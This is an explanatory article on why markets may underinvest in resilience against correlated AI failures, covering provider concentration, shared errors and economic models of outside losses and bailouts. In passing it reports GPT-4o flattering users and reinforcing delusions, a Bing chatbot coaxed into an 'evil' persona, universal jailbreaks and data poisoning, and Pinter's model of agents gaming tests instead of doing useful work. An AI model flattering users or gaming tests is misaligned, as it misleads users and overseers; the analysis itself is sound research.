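# Why markets may underinvest in resilience against correlated AI failures

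## What a correlated AI failure is

A correlated AI failure affects many users of artificial intelligence at the same time, either from one cause or because their systems behave alike. It can happen because few organisations that use advanced AI build it themselves. A hospital that drafts discharge letters with AI, or a bank that screens payments with it, typically sends text over the internet to a large general-purpose model that another company trained and runs. That company is the provider, and the hospital or bank is the deployer. A handful of providers serve very many deployers, so a fault at one provider can reach thousands of organisations in the same hour, including some with nothing else in common.

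Resilience is the ability to keep working, or recover quickly, when a system fails. It costs money every year, the failure it guards against may not come for decades, and much of the damage can fall on people who had no say in the preparations. Economists, insurers and regulators therefore disagree about whether anyone involved has enough reason to pay for it.

Correlated failure is a narrower idea than systemic risk, a term from the study of banking. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces that term through the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008, where it came to mean the breakdown of a whole system rather than its parts. If a thousand firms lose the same tool for an afternoon, that is a correlated failure even if no system breaks down.

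### How many systems come to fail at once

Most of the discussion concerns what happens when a component that many deployers share stops working or changes. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance by a large group of insurers, brokers and academics, lists several ways this can happen. A cloud region can go down, a popular application can ship with a bad setting, or a provider can retire a model on which many businesses rely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also includes a regulator's order that pulls a model from the market.

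A deliberate change to an AI model can harm many users at once, even if nothing malfunctions. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions.

Separate systems can also make the same mistake without sharing any component. Providers train on overlapping data and use similar designs, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. An attacker may therefore find one trick that works on all of them. Trout and colleagues give as examples poisoned training data and "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models. They add that researchers have so far only demonstrated such attacks, and that none has caused a major loss. Systems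 can also fail together without an attacker. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision) may settle on similar strategies at rival firms without the firms agreeing to do so. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), using more models from more providers did not remove the main cause of the shared errors.

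The remaining route is a cascade, in which systems set off failures in one another. Trout and colleagues give a small example from early 2023. Users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results on social media. The chatbot could search the web, and it picked up those posts as context for later conversations. This created an unplanned feedback loop in which the character became easier to bring out each time. Larger cascades could arise among agents that trade, negotiate or place orders with each other, where one agent's reaction becomes the next agent's input.

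These routes can combine. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs that followed similar rules and reacted to one another briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. Trout and colleagues use "correlation" only for separate systems that suffer from a common trigger, such as a court ruling that raises every deployer's liability. That kind of ruling produces correlated losses even when no system has malfunctioned. In its wider sense, "correlated failure" covers shared components, common mistakes and cascades.

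### Absent, or present and wrong

When an AI service stops working, staff see error messages, alert each other and turn to an alternative within minutes. They get no such signal if the service keeps running but gives wrong answers. Trout and colleagues describe agent failures as often silent, meaning that the agent appears to work normally while producing plausible errors.

The difference affects both how much harm a failure does and how it can be fixed. Suppose an update makes a model leave some drug allergies out of patient summaries. The harm grows until someone notices, and until then a hospital with a working second system has no reason to switch to it. Staff must then find and recheck every summary written since the update, as well as restore the service. Across many deployers, the errors also lean in the same direction. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model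 with a systematic bias, which would skew decisions in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Independent human errors tend to differ from firm to firm, so some of the damage cancels out, which doesn't happen with a shared bias.

### What resilience consists of

A backup is a second system, from a different source, that can take over when the first fails. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way for a bank to choose one. For each task, the bank identifies the next-best model from another provider and records how much quality it would lose by switching. The bank would also have to put the substitute through its own security and legal review before relying on it. Such a backup protects well against an outage but much less well against a mistake that both models make.

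Manual fallback means that people can still do the work by hand. It helps whatever the cause of the failure, provided the employer still has staff with the necessary skills. Staged updates send a new version to a few users first, so that a bad change shows up in one ward before it reaches a hundred hospitals. Spare capacity means unused resources elsewhere, such as empty beds at a neighbouring hospital. Financial reserves cover wages and claims while the service is down, but they do not provide care.

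One organisation's resilience also depends on that of others. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the city's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching the airports. Bengio and colleagues also find little concrete evidence of how well any of these resilience measures works for AI.

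### How few firms supply the models

Trout and colleagues, writing in July 2026, put three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) at over 80% of deployments. The newest estimates are higher, and come from *2026* (2026), a November report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Anthropic. The report covers what businesses pay for API access, which lets a company's software call a provider's model. Anthropic receives 55% of that money, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Together they receive 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. The survey behind the report reached nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article for a Chinese business newspaper.

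Investor surveys disagree about which provider leads. An earlier one, a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, gave OpenAI about 56% of business spending on models. For a shared failure, the size of the largest share matters much more than which provider holds it, because an ordinary fault affects one provider and leaves the other two running. By Menlo Ventures' count, the largest share rose from 40% to 55% in a year.

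Spending also overstates dependence somewhat. Because open models, which anyone may download and run, cost far less, they receive only 4% of spending but handle 19% of usage, up from 11% a year before. A provider cannot switch off a copy that a deployer runs on its own machines. But one Chinese model family, Kimi, receives 61% of what American businesses spend on open models, according to 岳.

Most models run in rented data centres, known as the cloud, where the largest companies' combined share has barely changed. Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the computing used by AI agents. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts their shares of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at 26%, 19% and 16%, or 61% together. Their combined share was 63% a year earlier and 61% two years before that, according to Synergy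 Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These spending figures cover all business use of the cloud, not only AI. Google both provides models and rents computing to others.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explained that this is due to cost, since training a leading model takes a very large sum up front, which a company with more customers can spread more thinly. At the time, there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

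Market share measures revenue, not how many deployers would have to stop work if a provider failed. Trout and colleagues give two reasons to expect fewer than the shares suggest. First, each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Second, Trout and colleagues write that most developers of AI applications keep a second provider's model ready to take over, although they give no figure for this. If they are right, the risk falls mainly on deployers without a backup.

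### A hundred hospitals

In a fictional example, one hundred hospitals rely on the same AI model. In any year there is a 1% chance that the model fails for a week. A failure costs each hospital $10 million. It costs people outside the hospitals, such as patients treated late and their families and employers, another $20 million per hospital. The cost to them is this high because all the hospitals lose the model at once, so none has spare capacity to take another's patients. Each hospital can buy a backup for $150,000 a year, which we assume for now always works.

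If the hospitals instead use 100 unrelated models, each with its own 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected loss is $100,000 a year for each hospital and $10 million a year for all of them. Expected loss is the average over many years, calculated as the chance of a failure times its cost. With one shared model, the expected total is also $10 million a year, or 1% of $1 billion. A hospital that looks only at its own accounts cannot tell the two cases apart.

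| | 100 unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no failure | about 37% | 99% |
| Hospitals' average loss in the worst 1% of years | about $44 million | $1 billion |

When hospitals use unrelated models, failures are frequent but usually come one or two at a time, and a year with five or more occurs about once in three centuries. When they share a model, almost every year passes without a failure, but in a rare year failures cost $1 billion in a week. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared model is a far worse problem for anyone who must cover all the hospitals' losses, such as an insurer or a government.

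The gap widens as more hospitals are added. If 1,000 hospitals used 1,000 unrelated models, the average loss in the worst 1% of years would fall from about $440,000 per hospital to under $200,000, because good and bad luck even out in a larger group. With one shared model, it stays at $10 million per hospital however many join. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) gives the general result that a shared model is a common exposure, which sets a floor under the worst losses that adding users does not lower.

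The hospitals lose $1 billion, but people outside them lose $2 billion in the same week, an expected $20 million a year. Economists call this outside loss an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that causes it. Neither the deployer nor the provider bears it. Much of it arises only because the hospitals fail together. When one hospital's system goes down alone, its neighbours can admit many of its patients. The common choice of model therefore adds a good deal to other people's expected loss without adding to the hospitals' own, even if no hospital chose badly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes the same point about AI suppliers in general: choices that are reasonable for each firm add up to a collective weakness.

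Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. A hospital that expects the government to cover its own $10 million share of the losses from a bad week has less reason to spend $150,000 a year on a backup.

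## The view that markets underinvest

On this view, markets underinvest because a precaution can be worth less to its buyer than to society. In the hospital example, a backup costs $150,000 a year. It prevents an expected loss of $100,000 a year for the hospital that buys it, and $300,000 a year for society as a whole, including the hospital. A hospital that buys one loses $50,000 a year on average, so none does, even though 100 backups would cost $15 million a year and prevent an average of $30 million in losses.

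The hospitals in this example underinvest even though they are careful and well informed, but this result depends on the numbers. At a price of $150,000, a backup benefits society if the chance of failure is above 0.5% a year, but it benefits the hospital only above 1.5%. Hospitals therefore underinvest only when the chance is between those two figures. If the chance is 1%, the outside loss must exceed $5 million per hospital for them to underinvest. So one can accept the logic and still doubt that a particular industry underinvests.

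Economists give several reasons why such a gap might open.

### Outside losses

In principle, the people who would bear the outside loss could pay the hospitals to be careful. Each hospital needs only another $50,000 a year to break even, which is very little per patient. But nobody knows in advance who will be ill in the week the model fails, and few patients can tell whether a hospital has a backup. Each patient would also be protected without having paid, so nobody collects the money. A court could instead make the provider pay for the outside loss, but that threat would do little to deter a provider that doesn't have $2 billion.

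Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI and security breaches. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive but also makes a breach more likely and more damaging. If some of the damage falls on outsiders, the firm deploys more AI than is best for society, because it weighs the whole gain against only part of the loss. The model has only one firm, so the result doesn't depend on correlated failures. The result applies to firms that give more capable systems wider access to their data before they have the controls to contain a breach.

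### Scarce substitutes

Free beds run out when all 100 hospitals lose the model in the same week. A hospital that keeps working that week protects its own patients and can also admit some from neighbouring hospitals. It earns its usual fee for them, which is far less than a bed is worth when hardly any are left.

The $300,000 is therefore an average. The first few backups in a region do much more good than the last few, and 60 might bring most of the benefit of 100. This weakens the claim that every hospital should buy one, but the market would still buy too few, because even the first hospital won't buy a backup unless it expects to earn an extra $5 million from its neighbours' patients during the failure.

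Backups can run short too. Suppose all 100 hospitals sign up with the same second provider, which has room for only 20 of them at short notice. Each backup then works one time in five, so it is worth $20,000 a year to the hospital and about $60,000 to society, and nobody should buy it at $150,000. The hospitals would need the provider to keep computing capacity idle, which a standby contract does not necessarily pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) lists limited capacity among the reasons a deployer may be stuck with one provider, since the cost of serving an extra client can rise sharply.

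High prices during the emergency could in theory reward a provider for holding capacity in reserve. But a hospital would bid at most the $10 million it stands to lose, while keeping the hospital running is worth $30 million in total.

### Precautions that depend on other firms' precautions

A firm can also have less reason to take precautions when other firms neglect theirs. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analyzed this problem for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag it accepts can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

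In their example with two airlines, a lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags, and it exposes the other airline to a 10% chance of loss from a transferred bag. If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 200, so it is worth buying. If the other airline does not screen, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bag destroys the plane anyway. This reduces the value of screening to 180, which is less than its cost, so the airline does not buy it.

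Both outcomes are stable. Each airline pays 185 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does. With any number of identical airlines, there is a range of screening costs over which either all screen or none do. In a computer network, where one infected machine can compromise all the others, the incentive to protect any one machine shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

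The hospitals could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the price of a backup falls to $90,000. If the other 99 hospitals have backups, one more is worth $100,000 to the last hospital, so it buys one. If none of the others do, a hospital with a backup would be the only one working during an outage and would have to take in many extra patients. Suppose the strain wipes out a fifth of what the backup saves. The backup is then worth only $80,000, and the hospital doesn't buy it. All 100 hospitals would be better off if they all bought backups, even counting only their own losses and not their patients'.

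A trap like this is fairly easy to escape, because every hospital prefers the outcome in which they all buy. They could sign an agreement, or a few large hospitals could buy first. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended the analysis to unequal firms and set out the conditions under which a change by some firms leads the others to change too.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* models a network of firms in which a failure at one can spread to others, and each firm decides how much to spend on prevention. A firm takes account of the damage that comes back to it, directly or through other firms, but ignores the damage that doesn't. It therefore spends too little, and the shortfall grows with the number of firms its failure can reach. For example, if a firm supplies ten others and each link has a strength of 0.05, the best level of prevention for the network as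 a whole is about one and a half times what the firm chooses, ignoring longer chains. In the model, a firm's best choice does not depend on what its neighbours do, so there is no better arrangement for them to agree on. Only a required minimum level of prevention, or cutting the links between firms, removes the shortfall.

The two models give different results because they treat losses differently. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a plane can be lost only once, so a neighbour's carelessness reduces the benefit of an airline's own precautions. In the network model, losses add up, so a firm's precautions are worth the same however many other threats it faces. An AI outage is closer to Kunreuther and Heal's model, since a hospital that has already stopped working cannot stop again. Wrong patient records arriving from many neighbours are closer to the network model, since each one adds harm.

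Neither model covers the simplest version of the hospital example, in which all 100 hospitals fail when the provider fails and none of them passes the failure on. Without links between firms, the network model predicts no underinvestment, because it counts only the institutions' own losses and not those of other people, such as patients.

### Expected rescue

A government that would let one hospital bear its own loss may be unable to let 100 do so in the same week. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) analyses this problem for banks. When only a few banks fail, the surviving ones can take them over. When many fail together, there are too few buyers, and the regulator's best course at that point is to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have an incentive to make the same investments as each other, so that if they fail, they fail together. The incentive is stronger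 for small banks than for large ones.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reached a similar conclusion about help that the authorities cannot target at particular banks, such as low interest rates. Because this help reaches every bank, the authorities use it only when many are in trouble. The more risk other banks take, the safer it becomes for another bank to take the same risk.

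Suppose the government would cover 80% of the hospitals' own losses if they all failed at once, and nothing if one failed alone. A hospital on the shared model then expects to lose $20,000 a year, while a hospital with its own, equally reliable model expects to lose $100,000. The expected bailout gives each hospital an $80,000-a-year incentive to use the shared model and cuts the value of a backup to $20,000 a year for hospitals that do.

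Both papers are about banks, whose failure can bring down the payment system within days. Nobody can be sure that a government would compensate hospitals, let alone travel agencies or law firms, for an AI outage. If these organizations don't expect a rescue, they don't have this reason to underinvest.

### Knowledge about shared risk

A hospital that uses a second provider's model as a backup assumes that the two models will not fail together, and checking that assumption is expensive. Studies cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that language models from different providers give the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Coming from different providers is therefore weak evidence that two models will fail independently, so someone has to test them against each other.

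Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million. No single hospital will pay that to protect itself against an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The 100 hospitals could split the bill at $20,000 each, but each would rather let the other 99 pay and then read the results. Economists call the results a public good because one hospital's use of them leaves just as much for the others, and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay.

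A hospital also cannot easily find out how exposed its neighbours are. It may not know which models the ambulance service, the blood laboratory and the other hospitals use. *The AI Resilience Gap* adds that even a firm that knew this could do little about the shared dependence through its own controls.

Employers may also underinvest in skill, because staff who can still write a discharge letter or check a dose without AI protect everyone who relies on their work, including the next employer they move to. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, treats this ability to check AI output as a public good and finds that people left to themselves rely on AI too much. In Meng's model, overreliance also arises because each person's reliance makes a shared failure more likely for everyone, and because each firm that uses more AI raises the output that its rivals must match. Meng assumes that crises become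 more likely as reliance grows and does not measure how strong the effect is.

In the same model, people estimate the risk from recent failures, so their estimate falls every year without one. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth each quiet year, it reaches 0.35% after ten years, and a backup worth $100,000 at a 1% risk looks worth $35,000. Meanwhile, the true risk rises as people rely more on AI. Meng acknowledges that someone who understood the whole process would not make this mistake. The mistake can cause underinvestment even when failures impose no losses on outsiders, and better information would correct it.

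### The pull of a shared model

Concentration itself may be harmful even when no individual firm has a reason to avoid it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen even if the shared system never breaks down.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets an independent ranking, and the top available candidate on that ranking may be better than the algorithm's second choice.

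Two firms may each choose an algorithm that is more accurate than recruiters, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people if they both used recruiters. An algorithm with this effect always exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

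The proof uses an algorithm just accurate enough that, if a firm's rival uses it, the firm does equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. The firm would do better if its rival used a recruiter. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm, but neither gains by giving it up alone. This result resembles Braess's paradox in road traffic, in which a new road can slow everyone down.

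The losses in the worked examples are small. With three candidates and two firms, hires are about 4% worse under one set of assumptions than they would be with recruiters. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect disappears for some kinds of ranking error, and for others a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. An algorithm far more accurate than the recruiters is better for everyone.

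*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of sources, however many firms and sources there are. The result assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues call the result reassuring, and their examples suggest that the usual loss is much smaller than this worst case. But the guarantee weakens if the rankings are systematically biased, and disappears if the bias can be arbitrarily large. It is therefore least reassuring when firms share a model that is wrong in the same direction for everyone.

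The result also depends on firms competing for the same limited thing. Two hospitals that each read their own patients' scans do not take patients from each other by reading scans the same way, so the argument does not directly apply to them.

A deployer that has settled on a model may also find it costly to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a deployer that adapts an established provider's model to its own work and gains experience that is useful only with that model. A new provider's model may be cheaper to adapt, but a deployer tied to the established one cannot switch and loses that saving. A backup therefore costs more than its subscription fee, because the hospital also has to learn to work with a second model.

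### What the provider earns from safety

A provider can often prevent a failure once for all its customers, at much lower cost than 100 separate backups. Tsoy works out how much it would spend on doing so. In the main model, one provider serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives a customer bad advice, and the agency then pays in fines or lost reputation. Events happen in this order:

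1. The provider decides how much extra safety training to do.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Accidents cost a firm b/(k + n^ρ)^β for each unit it sells, where n is the amount of training data the provider has added, k is the amount the firm has added, b is the size of the problem and β is how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's general data helps less with a firm's particular task than the firm's own data does. But the provider's data helps every firm, while a firm's own data helps only that firm.

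The provider may invest too little because it bears none of the accident costs. It gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model, and it wins only part of that extra value in bargaining. If firms pay a flat subscription, its share equals its bargaining power. With half the bargaining power and ρ at one half, it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the firms are adding data too. The firms would pay for more data as a group, but each negotiates its fee alone, after the provider has already invested.

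The firms then make up the difference. As long as they add data, their systems end up as safe as if the provider had done more, but each firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once. Safety is too low only when the provider does so much that the firms add nothing.

The deployers tend to err the other way. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, so much of its gain is their loss. With ten firms selling fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a fall in one firm's costs is worth four times as much to that firm as to the whole industry. If β is 1, each firm then aims for twice as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

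Industry profit leaves out customers, who also gain when firms' costs fall. Once Tsoy counts that gain, the ten firms invest only slightly too much, and five such firms would invest too little. This measure still omits the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds it in an appendix, but the result is unclear. More safety training prevents harm, but it also lets firms sell more, which causes more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. In another appendix, moving part of the existing accident costs from the firms to the provider only raises the fee to match.

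Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data and leaves out catastrophes. In the model, accidents rise in proportion to use, so no accident strikes all the firms at once. It is therefore unclear whether competition would push deployers to prepare for a shared outage. A firm would lose few customers if its rivals were also down, but a firm that kept working while the others were down would gain many.

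### Which causes need a shared failure

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Most of these proofs are about airlines, banks or hiring, so applying them to AI failures relies on analogy.

| Cause | What it rests on | Does it need correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside losses | Standard theory, with a proof for AI security breaches | No, but the losses grow when everyone fails together |
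| Scarce substitutes | Reasoning about limited capacity, without a formal model | Yes |
| Dependence on others' precautions | Proofs for airlines and for networks of financial firms | It needs failures that can spread, or overflow from failed neighbours |
| Expected rescue | Proofs for banks, carried over by analogy | Yes |
| Knowledge about shared risk | Standard theory of public goods | Yes, since the knowledge is about correlation |
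| The pull of a shared model | Proof for hiring | It needs identical decisions, but no failure |
| Provider's partial reward | Proof for everyday AI errors, carried over to outages by analogy | No |

Because of this distinction, a remedy can address some causes of underinvestment and leave others in place. If the 100 hospitals spread themselves over many unrelated models, neighbouring hospitals could usually take each other's patients, and the government would be very unlikely to face a $1 billion week. Scarce substitutes and expected rescue would then mostly stop mattering, but the provider's weak incentive would remain. Tsoy argues that when several providers compete for the same firms, fees fall but the providers' investment in safety stays the same.

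## The view that private incentives are largely enough

People who hold this view accept that a shared AI failure would hurt outsiders, but they dispute how often that changes what a firm buys. A hospital that buys a backup for its own reasons also protects its patients. If a backup cost $75,000 a year instead of $150,000, every hospital would buy one to avoid its own expected loss of $100,000, whether its patients stood to lose $5 million or $50 million. The disagreement is about whether a firm's private gains from staying open are large enough to cover the cost of preparing, and the $100,000 figure leaves out some of those gains.

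### Winning rivals' customers

A hospital that keeps running while the others are down can also treat their patients. If this brings in an extra $5 million of profit per failure, and the chance of failure is 1% a year, the extra profit is worth an average of $50,000 a year. That raises the backup's value to its buyer to $150,000 a year, which equals its price. Any larger windfall would make it profitable. If every buyer could count on this extra $5 million per failure, hospitals would underinvest only when the chance of failure was between 0.5% and 1% a year, instead of between 0.5% and 1.5%.

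But hospitals can't all count on this windfall, because each one that buys protection shrinks it for the others. Suppose each stopped hospital has some patients who can travel, and treating them elsewhere would earn $1 million in profit. The hospitals still running share these patients equally, but each has only enough beds and staff to earn up to $8 million from them in a week.

| Hospitals with a backup | Extra profit for each in a failure | Yearly value of a backup to each |
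|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 million | $180,000 |
| 11 | $8 million | $180,000 |
| 16 | $5.25 million | $152,500 |
| 17 | $4.9 million | $149,000 |
| 50 | $1 million | $110,000 |
| 100 | nothing | $100,000 |

Sixteen hospitals buy a backup and the seventeenth does not. Whether 16 is too few depends on the outside loss, meaning the harm a failure does to the people who depend on a hospital. The first 11 hospitals with backups can treat nearly all the patients who can travel, so the next five mostly take patients from the first 11. Each of those five saves itself $10 million in a failure, but its backup costs the equivalent of $15 million per failure ($150,000 a year for an average of 100 years). Those five backups are therefore worth their cost to society only if each prevents at least $5 million to $6 million of outside loss per failure. Patients could lose up to $20 million per hospital, so 16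 is probably too few. If the 100 firms were travel agencies whose customers lost little, 16 backups would be too many.

Hospitals may not get the windfall. Governments and insurers often fix hospital fees, so a hospital cannot charge more when beds are scarce. In the United States, federal law requires emergency departments to examine and stabilise anyone who arrives, whether or not they can pay. If fees only just cover the overtime, the windfall is zero and the backup is worth $100,000 again. If many of the new arrivals cannot pay, the only open hospital in town loses money. Retailers and software companies face fewer such duties, so the argument applies better to them.

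The windfall can also outlast the failure. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) cites research on the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which customers of the affected firms tended to switch to other suppliers. A hospital that gained an extra $1 million of business a year for five years this way would earn its $5 million. However, a shared failure leaves fewer running suppliers for customers to switch to.

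### What the supply-chain models prove

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which manufacturers decide whether to pay for a second supplier. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) models firms that each make a slightly different product from one critical input. A firm can buy the input at home, where it costs more but arrives more reliably, buy it abroad, or pay the set-up cost twice to have both options. A disaster can shut every supplier in one country at once, much as an AI provider's outage stops all its deployers.

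Two effects pull in opposite directions. A firm that stays open benefits its customers by more than they pay, and it ignores this extra benefit when it decides, so it tends to prepare too little. It also takes sales from other firms that stayed open, and it ignores their loss, so it tends to prepare too much. The balance depends on how buyers respond to prices:

- If buyers switch between rival products equally readily at every price, the two effects cancel exactly. Firms also charge more than their costs, so people buy too little of the product even in normal times. A government that corrects this with subsidies to buyers needs no policy on suppliers. A government that can't do so should subsidise second suppliers.
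- If buyers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, which is true of many consumer goods, taking sales from rivals is the larger effect. Even with the subsidies to buyers in place, firms then pay for too many second suppliers. In one standard version of this case, the customers' loss when a firm drops its second supplier is exactly half the firm's loss of profit, and the best policy is a tax equal to the whole set-up cost.

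Without subsidies to buyers, that standard version can imply either a subsidy or a tax on second suppliers, depending on how much people cut back on the whole category when its price rises. Suppose home and foreign suppliers cost the same and carry the same risk, each supply relationship has a 90% chance of avoiding its own private mishaps, and rival products are close substitutes (10 on the model's scale). The government should then subsidise second suppliers if the elasticity of demand for the category is above about 3.5, and tax them if it is below about 1.7. Between those values, the proof is inconclusive.

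The over-investment result assumes that the elasticity is above 1, which means that people can bear to go without the whole category for a while. Grossman and colleagues explain that otherwise the loss would be unlimited when every supplier fails at once. The result therefore covers goods like holidays or clothes, but not an essential service that disappears everywhere in the same week, as in the hospitals' case.

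Capponi and colleagues study the suppliers instead. A few suppliers sell similar inputs, and each must build capacity before it knows how high demand and costs will be. Buyers can order in advance or wait and buy at the spot price. Extra capacity makes a surge in demand cheaper to serve, but it also lowers the spot price, so buyers get part of the saving. A supplier that builds less can pass on its higher costs and add a markup.

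In the model, a supplier combines capacity K, which costs r per unit, with inputs L that it can still buy at the last minute for w. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much of production depends on the last-minute inputs. A planner who faced the same uncertainty as the firms would choose K so that

αrK = (1 − α) E[wL],

where E is the average over everything that might happen. The market adds a negative term on the right, E[(dp/dK) × Y], which is the fall in the price on the day multiplied by the amount sold on the day. Suppliers therefore always build less than the planner would.

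This proof requires that there are few suppliers, that their products are imperfect substitutes, that insurance doesn't cover every possible event, and that shocks hit everyone alike. It also assumes that suppliers can always meet demand at some price, though Capponi and colleagues find that the shortfall persists without that condition. The proof doesn't require disasters to be rare or managers to be short-sighted. The shortfall shrinks as suppliers become more numerous, more alike or quicker to expand. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge forces in the other direction, such as firms holding spare capacity to deter new competitors and buyers diversifying to weaken their suppliers' power over prices. The planner in their model would also not build enough capacity for every emergency.

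The two results concern different decisions, so both can hold at once. Deployers may sign up for too many backups to win each other's customers, much as Tsoy's deployers over-invest in safety. The backup providers may still keep too little computing capacity idle to honour all their contracts.

### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* whether market prices can also limit harm from AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to a task nobody asked for. For example, a coding agent might spend its effort on passing tests without writing software that works. The firm knows this can happen but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

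An agent with capacity A splits it into a useful part, a, and a diverted part, b. It chooses the split that maximises

m × Π(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π(a) is the firm's profit, and m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for disasters. The second term is the agent's score on the unwanted task. A larger ψ gives the score more weight, and b₀ sets how quickly the benefit of extra diversion runs out.

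If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms produce less and want fewer engineers, so engineers' wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI make the remaining useful capacity more profitable, so an agent gives up more profit with each further unit it diverts. This price effect discourages diversion, so only one outcome is possible if the risk of disaster is held fixed.

Pinter then makes the risk of a shared disaster rise with X, the total capacity that all agents divert. The probability that a disaster destroys part of everyone's output is 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. A disaster reduces profits but not test scores, so when agents expect others to divert more, profit matters less relative to the score. They then divert more themselves, which raises the risk further.

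This feedback can outweigh the restraint over part of the range, so the same economy can have more than one possible outcome. In Pinter's example, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle outcome is unstable because small errors in what agents expect push the economy away from it. The probability of disaster is about 14% in the low outcome and 99% in the high one, and expectations alone determine which of the two occurs. The example is extreme because its disaster destroys 99% of output. A single outcome is guaranteed if ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) is below 4(1 − γ), where ρ is the share of output that survives and γ measures how much output depends on useful AI.

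Firms in the model ignore how their own investment affects wages and the shared risk, so in an economy with one industry they install too much AI. In one example, firms together build 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best.

With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose agents in the software industry divert a lot of their capacity and agents in the electronic device industry divert very little. More AI in the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce, so software prices rise and software agents do more useful work. In Pinter's main example, one industry's agents divert about 61% of their capacity and the other's 0.25%, and the market invests too little in the second industry. A small expansion there raised welfare in 25 of 27 variations. The reversal disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

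One extension lets owners pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make diversion less rewarding. Owners don't necessarily buy too few checks, because when all firms check more, wages rise and useful work becomes less rewarding, which undoes part of the benefit. But shifting a little money from AI capacity to checks does raise welfare. In a second extension, one controller directs the agents of many firms. It takes account of the disasters it makes more likely, which encourages useful work, but it also gains from holding wages down, which encourages diversion. Either effect can be larger.

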